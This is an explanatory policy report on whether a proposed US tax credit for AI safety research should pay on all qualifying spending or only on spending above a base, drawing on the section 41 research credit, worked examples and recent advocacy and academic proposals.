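# Incremental and volume-based tax credits for AI safety research

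## How research tax credits work

A research tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by an amount that depends on how much the company spends on research. The United States has had one since 1981. Some advocates want a second credit for AI safety research, meaning work on why AI models behave as they do, how to keep them within their instructions and how to protect them from attackers. This *safety credit* is so far known only from proposals, so nearly all the evidence about how it might perform comes from the general research credit in section 41 of the federal tax code. Anyone designing a safety credit has to decide early whether it will apply to all research spending or only to spending above a threshold.

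The economic case for any research subsidy rests on spillovers, the benefits that reach people other than the firm that paid for the work. If a lab publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, its competitors and their customers gain too, but the lab has little reason to count those gains when it sets its budget. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* that most estimates put society's return on research in general at two to four times the firm's own. Safety research could fall above or below that range.

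### Credits and deductions

A deduction lowers a company's taxable income, while a credit lowers the tax itself. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a profitable company saves $210,000 from an extra $1 million of deductions and $1 million from a $1 million credit.

A company can deduct its domestic research costs in the year it incurs them, which tax lawyers call expensing, and also claim the credit on part of the same costs. The two tax breaks are worth roughly the same to an investor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that ordinary taxation raises the pre-tax return a research project must earn by 37.4%. Expensing cuts that increase to 8.5%, and adding the credit turns it into a 23.3% reduction, so a project can be viable even if it earns a lower return before tax than its investors receive after tax.

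Neither an incremental nor a volume-based credit helps a company much in a year when it owes no tax, unless the credit is refundable. Some governments offer refundable credits, which pay the company in cash when its tax bill is too small to use the full credit. The US section 41 credit is not refundable in this way, but companies can carry unused amounts forward for up to 20 years.

### The base, the average rate and the marginal rate

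A research tax credit covers only the research costs listed in the law. The total of these costs is the firm's *qualifying spending*, which section 41 calls "qualified research expenses". A *volume-based credit* pays a percentage of all qualifying spending. An *incremental credit* pays a percentage of only the spending above a *base*, which usually serves as an estimate of what the firm would have spent without the credit.

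Suppose a firm has $50 million of qualifying spending and a base of $40 million. A 10% volume-based credit pays it $5 million, and a 10% incremental credit pays it $1 million.

The *average rate* is the total credit divided by all qualifying spending. It determines what the credit costs the government, and here it is 10% for the volume-based credit and 2% for the incremental one. The *marginal rate* is the credit a firm earns on one more dollar of spending, which in this example is 10% under both designs. This is the rate that matters to a firm deciding whether to hire another researcher.

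The two designs have the same marginal rate here only because the $40 million base is fixed. If spending more this year raises the base, now or in later years, an extra dollar of spending yields less credit than the headline percentage implies. An accurate marginal rate accounts for that loss, which occurs under both of the main formulas in section 41.

### The two formulas in section 41

Congress created the research credit as a temporary 25% credit in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, changed and renewed it many times, and made it permanent in 2015. Section 41 now contains four credits, including two narrow ones for university basic research and energy research. Most claimants choose between the other two, the *regular credit* and the *alternative simplified credit* (ASC).

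The regular credit is 20% of qualifying spending above a base:

> Regular credit = 20% × (current spending − base)
>
> Base = the larger of (a) fixed-base percentage × average gross receipts of the previous four years, and (b) half of current spending

The fixed-base percentage measures how research-intensive the firm used to be. For a company that had both research spending and sales between 1984 and 1988, it is the ratio of research spending to sales over those years, capped at 16%. For younger companies, the law sets it at 3% for the first five years, then gradually moves it to a figure based on the company's own early record. Multiplying the percentage by recent receipts adjusts for the firm's present size. Part (b), the *minimum base*, means the firm earns credit on no more than half of its current spending, however low the first calculation comes out.

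The ASC ignores sales altogether and looks only at recent research:

> ASC = 14% × (current spending − half of average spending over the previous three years)

A flat 6% of current spending replaces this formula for firms that lack the three-year record.

A hypothetical company has $120 million of qualifying spending this year, after $60 million, $80 million and $100 million in the previous three years. Its fixed-base percentage has settled at 3%. The table shows both credits at two levels of past sales.

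| | Average receipts of $1 billion | Average receipts of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of average receipts | $30 million | $90 million |
| Half of current spending | $60 million | $60 million |
| Base for the regular credit | $60 million | $90 million |
| **Regular credit** | **$12 million** | **$6 million** |
| Base for the ASC | $40 million | $40 million |
| **ASC** | **$11.2 million** | **$11.2 million** |

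The company does slightly better under the regular credit with the smaller sales figure but would choose the ASC with the larger one, even though its research is identical in both columns.

The marginal rate, which is the credit earned on another dollar of research, depends on how the base is set. In the first column the minimum base applies, so another dollar of research adds 50 cents to the base and earns 10 cents of credit. In the second column the base depends on past sales, which this year's research spending doesn't affect, so another dollar earns the full 20 cents even though the average rate is only 5%. Under the ASC, another dollar earns 14 cents now but raises the three-year average used in each of the next three years, which reduces those years' credits. The Congressional Research Service estimates the resulting marginal rate at about 8%.

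In 2014, the latest year with published figures, corporations claimed $7.8 billion under the ASC, 73% more than under the regular credit. The Congressional Research Service suggests the ASC is more popular because it is generally easier to calculate and because a base that uses only recent research spending suits many companies better. The research credit has grown since then, and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects it to cost $188.9 billion in revenue over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, the second-largest amount for any corporate tax break.

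### Which research and which costs count

To earn the general credit, research has to pass what tax advisers call the four-part test. In outline:

1. The cost must be a research expense of the kind the tax code lets a business deduct.
2. The work must seek information that is technological in nature. Computer science qualifies.
3. The firm must intend to use that information in a new or improved product, process, piece of software or technique, either for sale or for use in its own business.
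4. Substantially all of the work must be a process of experimentation, in which the firm starts out uncertain how to reach its goal and tries alternatives.

Only research carried out in the United States counts. For a qualifying project, the credit covers the wages of the people doing the research, the supplies they use up, payments for rented computing and, in most cases, 65% of what the firm pays outside contractors. It generally does not cover equipment or buildings.

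The exclusion of purchased equipment matters for AI because computing is such a large cost. If a safety team costs its lab $10 million in wages, $20 million in rented computing and $4 million in contract research, its qualifying spending is $32.6 million, because only $2.6 million of the contract work counts. If the lab ran the same experiments on chips it had bought, the $20 million would largely stop qualifying, and the total would fall to about $12.6 million.

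A fair amount of AI safety work already appears to meet the four tests, though this is an inference. A team that tries several training methods to make an unreleased model refuse dangerous requests more reliably is running software experiments to improve a product. The same is true of a team that builds a new monitoring tool for the lab's own systems, or invents new ways to attack a model so that it can harden the next version. A tax examiner would probably see this work as ordinary software development, and its safety purpose should make no difference.

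Other safety work is less likely to qualify. Running a standard set of evaluations on each new model before release resembles routine testing, which the credit excludes, although designing a new evaluation may well qualify. The credit also excludes research on a product after its commercial release. This is a problem for AI companies because they learn much of what they know about a model's failures by watching people use it, and because it is unclear when a patched model becomes a new product. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could fail the third test if the lab has no product or internal use in mind. Writing policies for who may approve a risky deployment is unlikely to qualify because it is hardly technological.

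A safety credit would add to the subsidy for safety work that already qualifies for the research credit, and would provide the first such subsidy for the rest. Its effect on a lab's budget would depend partly on how much of each kind of work the lab does. A broad definition of safety research would cover more of the work that now gets no credit, but tax officials would have to judge activities they can currently reject under the four-part test.

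### The deduction or the credit: one of them shrinks

Because the government pays part of a company's research costs through the credit, Section 280C of the U.S. Code, *Certain Expenses for Which Credits Are Allowable*, bars the company from claiming both the full credit and a full deduction for the same spending. The company must either reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit or keep the whole deduction and have the credit cut by a percentage equal to the top corporate tax rate.

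For a corporation paying 21% tax, both options give the same net benefit. The hypothetical company above has $120 million of research and a regular credit of $12 million. If it gives up $12 million of deductions, it pays $2.52 million more in tax, for a net benefit of $9.48 million. If it takes the reduced credit instead, the credit is $9.48 million. The options are not equivalent for owners of unincorporated businesses, who pay tax at other rates.

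The section 280C reduction largely lapsed for three years. The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act made companies spread their domestic research deductions over five years starting in 2022. It also changed section 280C so that the reduction applied only where the credit was larger than the deduction. This effectively switched off the reduction, which the Congressional Research Service thinks may have been an accident. In those years, companies deducted their research spending more slowly but kept the full credit.

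The tax law of July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, reversed both changes. It restored immediate deduction of domestic research costs in a new section 174A and brought back the choice between a smaller deduction and a smaller credit. Morgan Lewis expects most taxpayers to face this choice (*New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service dates the return of this choice to 2026 in one passage and 2025 in another. The effective-date provisions printed with the U.S. Code's *Domestic research or experimental expenditures* (2025) support the earlier date, since they apply the new rules to taxable years beginning after December 31, 2024. Small businesses that met a gross-receipts test also had until July 2026 to apply the rules retroactively to years beginning after 2021.

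The Congressional Research Service calculated that the reinstated reduction offset about half of what research investors would otherwise have gained from the return to immediate deduction.

The research-credit part of section 280C refers only to the credit under section 41, so a safety credit placed elsewhere in the code would not be reduced unless Congress extended the rule to cover it. Suppose a lab spends another $1 million on safety research that qualifies for both the deduction and the general research credit. The deduction saves it $210,000. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the general credit's average effective rate on extra research is 8.2%, which makes the credit worth about $65,000 after the reduction. The lab therefore bears about $725,000 of the cost under present law.

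If Congress also offered a 25% safety credit, the rate in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), and let firms claim both credits on the same dollar, the lab's share would fall further. It would be about $475,000 if the new credit were exempt from the reduction and about $528,000 if it were not. These figures are illustrative and leave out any conditions on a real safety credit.

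### Whether any safety credit is law

In March 2025, Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, would begin pressing Republicans to include its proposed tax credit in that year's budget package. The package became law in July 2025, and its known changes to research taxation concern the general research deduction and credit.

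We found no federal tax credit for AI safety research, either enacted or introduced as a bill. We did not search state legislatures or news from autumn 2026, so a state bill or a recent federal one could exist.

Congress has considered related ideas. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) summarises a bill, introduced in February 2026, that would create a 30% credit for the cost of training employees in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Nothing in the summary suggests that safety research would qualify. H.R. 6402 is closer in purpose. According to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*, it would support research into safer AI models through federal grants, so a grant-making body, rather than companies' tax departments, would choose the projects.

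## The case for paying only above a base

A tax credit can only affect spending that a firm has not yet decided on. If a lab already plans to employ forty safety researchers, a credit on their salaries raises its profits without adding anyone to the team, whereas a credit on a forty-first salary might lead it to hire one more person. Supporters of incremental credits therefore want the government to pay only towards researchers beyond the first forty.

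### What a correct base saves

Suppose a lab would spend $100 million on safety research with no credit, and $110 million if each extra dollar earned it 20 cents. A 20% volume-based credit pays the lab $22 million, of which $20 million is a *windfall*, meaning credit for research it would have done anyway. A 20% incremental credit with a base of $100 million pays $2 million. Both credits lead the lab to do the same $10 million of extra research, because each extra dollar earns 20 cents under either one.

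These figures are invented, but they follow an example from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009) describes a hypothetical firm that already plans $1,000 of research and would do another $100 only with the credit. A flat 20% credit costs the government $220, while an incremental credit at the same rate with an ideal base costs $20.

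GAO also considers a flat credit with a cap. The cap limits the credit's cost, but if the firm reaches the cap on research it had already planned, the extra $100 of research earns no credit and the firm drops it. Similarly, under a 20% safety credit capped at $10 million per lab, the lab above would collect the full $10 million on its first $50 million of spending, and the credit would give it no reason to spend more than $100 million.

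In the lab example, the volume-based credit buys about 45 cents of new research per dollar of lost revenue, and the incremental credit buys $5. The $5 figure would hold even if the lab responded less strongly, because with a correct base the government pays 20 cents for each new dollar of research and nothing for the rest. If the credit raised spending only to $105 million, the volume-based version would cost $21 million for $5 million of new research, while the incremental version would cost $1 million. So the base is most valuable when firms barely respond to the credit. GAO found that past studies leave considerable uncertainty about how strongly firms respond, so a weak response is a real possibility.

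The government could also use the savings to raise the rate. If the lab's new research grew in proportion to the rate, a 40% incremental credit would produce $20 million of new research for $8 million, still well under half the cost of the 20% volume-based credit.

Many other countries began with incremental credits, and *Fiscal Incentives for Business R&D* (Köhler, Larédo and Rammer, 2012) gives two reasons. Governments wanted to reward extra effort rather than support the same research every year. They also expected false claims to be easier to catch. A firm that inflates this year's research also inflates its future base, so it has to exaggerate more each year to keep gaining. French and German officials, who shared their preparatory studies, expected about 30% of firms to overstate their research at first. The German minister found that intolerable, while the French minister thought an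 incremental scheme would make the overstatement impossible to sustain. The argument about false claims works only if the base is built from the firm's own past claims.

### What happens if the base is wrong

All of these savings depend on the base equaling what the firm would have spent without the credit. GAO says policymakers cannot know that amount, so any base will be an approximation. The table shows what errors in the base would cost for the same lab at the same 20% rate, assuming that the lab's spending does not affect its base.

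| Base | Credit paid | Windfall | New research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (volume-based credit) | $22 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $12 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $80 million | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | None | $10 million |
| $108 million | None | None | None |

Setting the base too low wastes money but preserves the incentive, while setting it too high can remove the incentive, as in the last row. Suppose the value the lab places on an additional dollar of research falls steadily, from $1 when it spends $100 million to 80 cents when it spends $110 million. The extra $10 million is then worth $9 million to the lab, which will spend it only if the credit covers the other $1 million. A base of $105 million gives a credit of exactly $1 million, but a base of $108 million gives only $400,000, so the lab stays at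 $100 million.

A cautious legislator would therefore set the base low and accept some windfall. Congress did this with the general research credit after trying several other formulas.

### How Congress has tried to set the base

The original credit of 1981 applied only to spending above the firm's average for the previous three years. The formula was based on the assumption that a firm's recent research was a fair guide to its future research. Like today's ASC, it reduced a firm's later credits whenever the firm increased its research. Rao and Simcoe write in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that some firms even faced negative credit rates.

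GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that the credit had produced between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of extra research from 1981 to 1985, at a cost of $7 billion in revenue. It suggested replacing the moving average with a fixed base that would rise with national output.

In 1989 Congress fixed part of the base, each firm's ratio of research to sales from 1984–88, but tied the base's growth to the firm's own sales. Because those years were over, a firm could increase its research without raising its future base. The regular credit still uses this formula.

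The ratio soon went out of date, and Rao and Simcoe point out that it becomes less relevant after a merger or a change in a firm's line of business. Firms also had to prove what they had spent in the mid-1980s, and many no longer had the records. Tassey (2007), in *Tax incentives for innovation*, adds that the formula only shifted the problem of a rising base to firms with growing sales, and that small, research-intensive companies could suffer most. Tassey favours a flat credit, but the objection follows from the formula itself.

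For many firms, the 1984–88 ratio produced a base so low that the minimum base, half of current spending, applied instead. GAO estimated that these firms made up about 71% of all research credit claimants in 2005. The Congressional Research Service estimated from tax data for 2019 to 2021 that the minimum applied to 98% of corporations using the regular credit.

Other firms earned nothing because their research had shrunk relative to sales since the 1980s, so the old ratio gave them a base above their current spending. GAO's *Tax Policy* (1995) suggested that Congress could require reviews of the base and adjust it as needed. A year later, Congress offered an alternative credit with the same thresholds for every firm. It paid 1.65% on research between 1% and 1.5% of average receipts, 2.2% on research between 1.5% and 2%, and 2.75% on anything above 2%. A firm with average receipts of $1 billion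 and $50 million of research would have earned about $1 million.

This helped firms whose research intensity had fallen, but the thresholds were a very poor guide to what any particular firm would have spent without the credit. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the ratio of research to sales among firms claiming the credit ranged from 1.2% to 16.9% across industries. A 2% threshold is far too low for an industry at the top of that range and too high for one at the bottom to reach. Congress raised the rates twice and then repealed this version of the credit from the start of 2009.

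By then it had created the ASC. The 2006 law returned to the three-year average but set the base at half of it, with a rate of 12% that Congress later raised to 14%. Firms no longer needed records from the 1980s, and most companies that did research could expect some credit every year. In exchange, the government accepted large windfalls. A firm that spends a steady $100 million a year has a base of $50 million and collects $7 million annually under the ASC. It would have earned nothing under the 1981 formula. GAO observed that only the ASC's lower rate contained the cost of these windfalls.

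The Congressional Research Service concludes that the attempt to confine the credit to incremental research has not succeeded. A new credit would face the same problem that made the formulas fail, even if, as a supporter could argue, the principle is sound. A firm's own recent research is probably the best predictor of what it would do next, but using it as the base penalises growth. Congress can avoid the penalty by using figures that don't depend on current research, but these tend to be poor predictors.

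### Which base would suit safety research

A safety credit would need its own base, because the formulas for the two main credits measure a firm's research as a whole. Section 41 already has a separate base for its university basic research credit, which is also meant to approximate what the firm would have spent anyway. The obvious candidates for a safety base are a share of the firm's gross receipts, a share of its total research spending, and its past safety spending. The figures below are all hypothetical.

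The base could be a percentage of gross receipts, which are easy to check and don't change directly when a lab hires another safety researcher. If Congress used the 3% that the regular credit assigns to young companies, a lab with average receipts of $10 billion would have a base of $300 million. A lab that size planning to spend $110 million on safety would have to nearly triple that budget before earning any credit, so it would probably ignore the credit.

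The 3% figure is too high for this purpose because Congress chose it for all of a company's research. A rate of 1% would give this lab the correct base of $100 million. But a second lab with the same safety plans and only $500 million of receipts would have a base of $5 million, and would collect $21 million for the same $10 million of new research. A receipts base mostly measures a lab's sales, so it would also change as sales grew. If the first lab's average receipts doubled to $20 billion, its base would rise to $200 million even if its safety plans had not changed. Tassey makes this objection to the 1989 formula.

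A base of 5% of total research spending would at least compare safety with the rest of the lab's technical work. A lab that spends $2 billion on research would have a base of $100 million. If it spent $110 million of its research budget on safety, a 20% credit on the $10 million above the base would pay $2 million.

But the base now depends on the lab's capability research, the work that makes its models more powerful. Another $100 of capability research raises the base by $5, which reduces the lab's credit by $1. Extra safety research also raises the base, which cuts the marginal rate from 20% to 19%. The lab earns the most by shifting money from capability to safety. Shifting $100 leaves total research and the base unchanged, so the lab earns the full $20, even if it only relabels capability work as safety work.

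A 1% charge on capability research is unlikely to slow a lab that wants to expand, though some advocates may welcome it. The charge also lasts only as long as the lab is earning the credit. If this lab added $200 million of capability research, its base would reach $110 million and its credit would fall to zero. Further capability research would then carry no charge, and the safety incentive would have weakened just as the lab was building more powerful models. Congress could choose this base to reward labs that devote a larger share of their research to safety, but it is a poor estimate of what they would have spent on safety anyway.

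**Past safety spending** is the most direct guide to a lab's plans, but averages work badly when budgets are growing quickly. For example, a lab might have spent $12.5 million, $25 million and $50 million on safety over the last three years, and be set to spend $100 million this year without a credit. Its three-year average is about $29 million. If a 20% credit above that average raised spending to $110 million, the credit would cost about $16 million. With half the average as the base, as in the ASC, it would cost about $19 million, not far below the $22 million cost of a volume-based credit. A moving average would also reduce the reward for growth, as it did under the 1981 credit.

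Congress could avoid that penalty by fixing the base at the lab's safety spending in a year that has already ended, and then raising it with national output, as GAO suggested in 1989. This option comes closest to what supporters of an incremental credit want, because the lab's later spending would not affect its base. But the base would still go out of date. If a lab spent $50 million in the chosen year and its base grew by 5% a year, the base would be about $64 million five years later. If the lab's spending that year would be $100 million without a credit and $110 million with one, a 20% credit would cost about $9 million. A volume-based credit would cost $22 million, and an incremental credit with the correct base of $100 million would cost $2 million.

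The lab would also have to work out what it spent on safety in a year when the tax code had no definition of safety research, and a lab founded later would need a start-up rule. Resetting the base every few years would keep it closer to what labs currently plan to spend. But GAO warned that firms expecting regular updates take into account that more research now means a higher base later, which brings back the problem Congress tried to fix in 1989.

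## The case for paying on all qualifying spending

Each base that Congress has tried has gone out of date, penalised growing firms or suited them poorly. Supporters of volume-based credits would drop the base. A firm would multiply its qualifying spending for the year by the rate and claim the result, as firms already do in Canada and France. It would need no records from earlier years. The marginal and average rates would be equal, so a 10% credit would take ten cents off the cost of every dollar of qualifying research. Rao and Simcoe add that firms can predict such a credit more easily, which helps those with steady research budgets.

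### Keeping a team at the same size

A credit can affect whether a lab keeps its safety researchers as well as whether it hires more. Suppose a lab with a steady safety budget of $100 million adds a team costing $30 million a year and then keeps it. The table shows the extra credit the lab would earn for the team if Congress applied the 1981 formula, today's ASC, or a flat credit at a rate discussed below to safety spending.

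| Year | 25% above the three-year average | 14% above half the three-year average | Flat 8.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.5 million | $4.2 million | $2.46 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $3.5 million | $2.46 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | $2.8 million | $2.46 million |
| 4 and after | None | $2.1 million | $2.46 million |

The 1981 formula is the most generous at first, but by the fourth year the whole cost of the team is in the base. The lab would then lose no credit by disbanding the team, whereas it would lose $2.46 million a year under the flat credit. The growth condition proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation also gives no credit to a lab with a constant budget, because spending has to exceed the previous year's.

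A supporter of incremental credits could point out that a flat credit often pays for a team the lab had already decided to keep. But if the managers would otherwise cut the safety budget from $130 million to $100 million, the correct base is $100 million. The three-year average of $130 million is too high to give them any reason to keep the team. An average of past spending doesn't account for cuts the lab would otherwise make, and a safety team that brings in no revenue is probably easier to cut than most.

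### Losing later credits by spending now

A flat credit also doesn't penalize a firm later for spending more now. Under the 1981 formula, a firm that spent another $1 million on research could earn $250,000 in credit at once. But that spending also raised its base by about $333,000 in each of the next three years, cutting its credit by about $83,000 each year. These cuts add up to $250,000, so the firm gained only by getting the money early. At the 6.82% interest rate that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) uses for the alternative simplified credit (ASC), getting it early was worth about $31,000, or 3% of the extra spending.

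For some firms, the credit's marginal rate was negative. If a firm was below its base one year but expected to be above it for the next three, another $1 million of research earned no credit that year and reduced its later credits by about $219,000 in present value. Its marginal rate was about minus 22%, so the credit gave it a reason to delay research.

The ASC has a milder version of the same problem, which is why its marginal rate is about 8% and not 14%.

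### A flat credit for the same money

CRS suggests that Congress could replace the present formulas with a flat credit of about 8.2% on all eligible spending. It estimates that this would cost about the same revenue as the current credit and give firms about the same incentive. A base is meant to provide more incentive for less money, but by this estimate it has little advantage over a flat credit because of how the current formulas calculate the credit.

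The minimum base already turns the regular credit into a 10% volume-based credit for nearly every corporation that uses it. Under the ASC, a firm with steady spending has an average rate of 7%, close to its marginal rate, so that credit is nearly volume-based too. CRS calculates a combined rate of 8.2% by weighting the two credits by the research claimed under each and adjusting for the partial exclusion of contract costs.

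Individual firms' credits would still change. For a firm held by the minimum base, the credit would fall from 10% of qualifying spending to 8.2%, while for a firm on the ASC with steady spending, it would rise from 7% to 8.2%. Fast-growing firms on the ASC would lose. The hypothetical company that raised its research spending from $60 million to $120 million in three years collects $11.2 million under the ASC and would get $9.84 million under the flat credit. An AI lab whose research budget is growing quickly would probably also lose.

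CRS also notes that most other federal tax credits have had no base. Firms seem willing to accept a smaller credit to avoid a complicated base, since the ASC is more popular than the regular credit even though CRS says it is generally worth less.

Rao and Simcoe also suggest a simpler volume-based credit at a lower rate. They present it as one possible reform, in a chapter that describes its ideas for simplification as informed speculation, and they acknowledge that large volume-based credits can be expensive. Their main reason is that firms receive much less than the advertised rates. They use Treasury figures for 2013, when the corporate tax rate was 35% and firms had to give up part of the benefit to avoid claiming it twice:

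| How firms claimed in 2013 | Share of qualifying spending | Headline rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular credit, base above the minimum | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Regular credit, minimum base | About 28% | 20% | 6.5% |
| ASC | 69% | 14% | 5% |

Only the firms in the first row had the strong incentive that a base is supposed to provide, and they accounted for 3% of the spending.

### Choosing the rate

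With a flat credit, Congress can also set the incentive directly. CRS calculates the rate that would make up for the benefits of research that firms don't capture:

> Credit rate = 1 − (r ÷ b + d) ÷ (r + d)

Here *r* is the after-tax return a research investment must earn, about 6.8% in the CRS model. The annual rate at which research loses value is *d*, which CRS puts at 17.45%, and *b* is society's return divided by the firm's. If society's return is twice the firm's, the formula gives a credit of 14%, although CRS prints 12% in one passage. If it is four times the firm's, the credit is 21%.

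CRS calculates that Congress would have to raise the regular credit's headline rate from 20% to 52%, and the ASC's from 14% to 36%, to provide the same incentive as a flat 21% credit. A legislator could struggle to explain why a 52% credit is needed to cut the cost of a dollar of research by 21 cents. The formula alone can't determine the rate for a safety credit, because the value of *b* for safety research could be very different from the average for all research.

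### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's safety credit

*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, is the most developed academic proposal for a safety credit. They write that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a credit for safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and they would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters when the government sees AI development as a race.

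In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that even if the leading labs can already afford safety research, the problem is how they allocate their money. His model is the orphan drug credit, which directed well-funded drug companies towards rare diseases. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, left it with 1% to 2%. In his view, a credit would matter when a research director decides where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

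Arbel adds that Congress could raise or lower the support as AI progress speeds up or stalls, and that the research could help future regulators, who can't yet say with much confidence which safety measures labs should have to adopt.

The article's abstract and Arbel's essay give no rate for the credit and don't mention a base. The credit may be volume-based, since its model, the orphan drug credit, pays 25% of a year's qualifying clinical testing costs, according to Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. Arbel says he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit mechanisms to separate safety research from capability research, but his essay does not describe them.

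The tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed an earlier draft of the proposal, which would have required firms to show verifiable spending on activities such as alignment research, testing against attacks, interpretability and staff training. The categories would start broad and be refined as the field matured.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests a simpler subsidy without a base. A lab would deduct an extra 50% of its safety researchers' salaries from its taxable income. At a 21% tax rate, a profitable lab would save 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, as much as it would with a 10.5% volume-based credit on wages.

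### Does redirecting money require a volume-based credit?

Arbel's argument depends on the marginal rate, which is the credit rate on the next dollar spent. A research director with $10 million to spend on rented computing might have to choose between a capability project worth $12 million to the lab and a safety project worth $10.5 million. Without a safety credit, the director would pick the capability project. The general research credit makes no difference if both projects qualify, and it increases the capability project's advantage if only that project qualifies.

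A 20% safety credit adds $2 million to the value of the safety project, which is enough to change the decision. An incremental credit has the same effect as a volume-based one, as long as the lab is already above its base and the extra spending doesn't raise that base. A flat credit of 8.2% would add only $820,000, and the director would still choose the capability project. So Arbel has a good argument for a high marginal rate on safety research, but not for paying for computing that the lab had already assigned to safety.

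The rate might also have to be very high. If the capability project were worth $15 million, the safety credit would have to exceed 45% to change the decision. Arbel thinks labs already have such strong incentives to do capability research that it would be irrational for them to scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy towards it. This seems inconsistent with his hope that the subsidy will redirect their research. Relabelling a capability project as safety research is usually cheaper than replacing it with a safety project, so a credit too small to tempt a lab to relabel is probably too small to persuade it to switch projects.

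For computing, the definition of qualifying spending could matter more than the base. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, the general credit covers rented computers but not a lab's own, and Treasury rules require the rented ones to be off the firm's premises. If a safety credit copied these rules, neither an incremental nor a volume-based design would reward a director for moving one of the lab's own clusters to safety research.

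### The reply from the volume side

Supporters of volume-based credits can accept this argument about the marginal rate but reply that real incremental credits rarely give firms the 20% in the example. The 1981 credit had a nominal rate of 25%, but a firm that stayed above its base got an effective marginal rate of about 3%. Under today's two formulas, most firms get only 8% to 10%. If a flat credit gives firms the same incentive for the same lost tax revenue, using a base only adds paperwork.

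This argument is strong against the formulas Congress has used but weaker against incremental credits in general, because the low marginal rates come from the minimum base and the moving average. A safety credit could avoid both by using a fixed base like the one GAO suggested in 1989. A 20% credit would then pay a lab the full 20 cents for each additional dollar it spent above the base. The base would become less accurate with time, but this would matter less if the credit expired after a few years.

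However, Congress would have to leave out the minimum base, which it included in both the 1981 and 1989 formulas. In a safety credit, a minimum base would cut the marginal rate from 20% to 10% for any lab that more than doubled its safety spending from the base year.

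## Credits that combine a volume rate with a growth condition

A government can also try to reward a lab both for the size of its safety programme and for expanding it. The cost depends on how the law combines the two rewards. For the safety credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in March 2025, the cost could vary about a hundredfold depending on how one ambiguous condition is interpreted.

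### The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% credit for research in eight areas: AI security, safety, alignment with human values, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. Many researchers would define safety more narrowly. The growth condition seems to apply to total spending across the eight areas, so a lab could shrink its interpretability team and still qualify by spending more on privacy.

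A lab would have to publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them. It would also have to maintain a public safety framework covering areas such as risk assessment, security, human oversight and incident response. Haykel adds in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explainer, that the framework should state in advance what the lab will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had public frameworks of this general kind, so they might have to change little to meet the framework requirement. The publication requirement could matter more, because outsiders could then judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful research.

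The credit would expire after ten years. The group chose that period to give labs time to plan their investments and to make Congress review the results.

The remaining requirement is the growth condition, named "maintenance of effort" in the proposal. The name is misleading because a lab that only maintained its effort would receive no credit.

### Two readings of the growth condition

The proposal says that a lab's investments "must exceed previous year's baseline spending" on the same kind of research. It doesn't specify whether a lab that meets this condition gets a credit for 25% of all such spending or only 25% of the amount above the baseline.

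The explainer's worked example suggests that the credit applies to all qualifying spending. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research, and applies the 25% rate to the full $40 million to get a $10 million credit. The calculation doesn't use last year's spending. On this reading, Matrix must increase its spending to get a credit, but the size of the increase doesn't affect the size of the credit. Axios also reported the rule as a condition for qualifying. Yet the explainer says the rule is meant to reward new investment and avoid subsidising existing investment, which would require a credit on the excess alone.

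The table shows the result of each reading for Matrix, assuming that it also spent $40 million last year. The figures were calculated for this report and do not come from the proposal.

| Spending this year | 25% of everything, if spending grows | 25% of the increase only |
|---|---|---|
| $40.0 million | None | None |
| $40.1 million | $10.03 million | $25,000 |
| $44 million | $11 million | $1 million |
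| $50 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

If the credit covers all of Matrix's research spending, raising that spending from $40.0 million to $40.1 million earns Matrix about $10 million for an extra $100,000 of research. If its annual spending grew by 1% a year until the credit expired, it would rise from $40 million to only $44.2 million over the ten years, and Matrix would collect about $106 million in credits. If only the increases counted, it would collect about $1 million. Salaries usually rise by more than 1% a year, so Matrix could earn the full credit every year while its team shrank.

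The all-spending reading has one strength. Once a lab has passed the threshold, each further dollar earns 25 cents, and no formula subtracts that dollar from next year's credit. But each further dollar also raises next year's threshold by a dollar, and a lab that falls just short of the threshold loses the entire credit. This also gives labs a reason to time their spending.

The increase-only reading is far cheaper but gives a growing lab almost no incentive to spend more. An extra dollar spent this year earns a 25-cent credit but raises next year's base by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At the 6.82% interest rate used earlier, the marginal rate is about 1.6%, roughly half what the 1981 research credit gave firms that stayed above their base.

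Congress could soften the threshold by phasing the credit in, but the phase-in would have to be very long. If the rate rose gradually from zero to 25% as spending grew by 10%, Matrix would gain $11 million of credit by adding $4 million of research. The full credit would exceed the cost of the extra research needed to earn it unless Matrix had to increase its research spending by at least a third.

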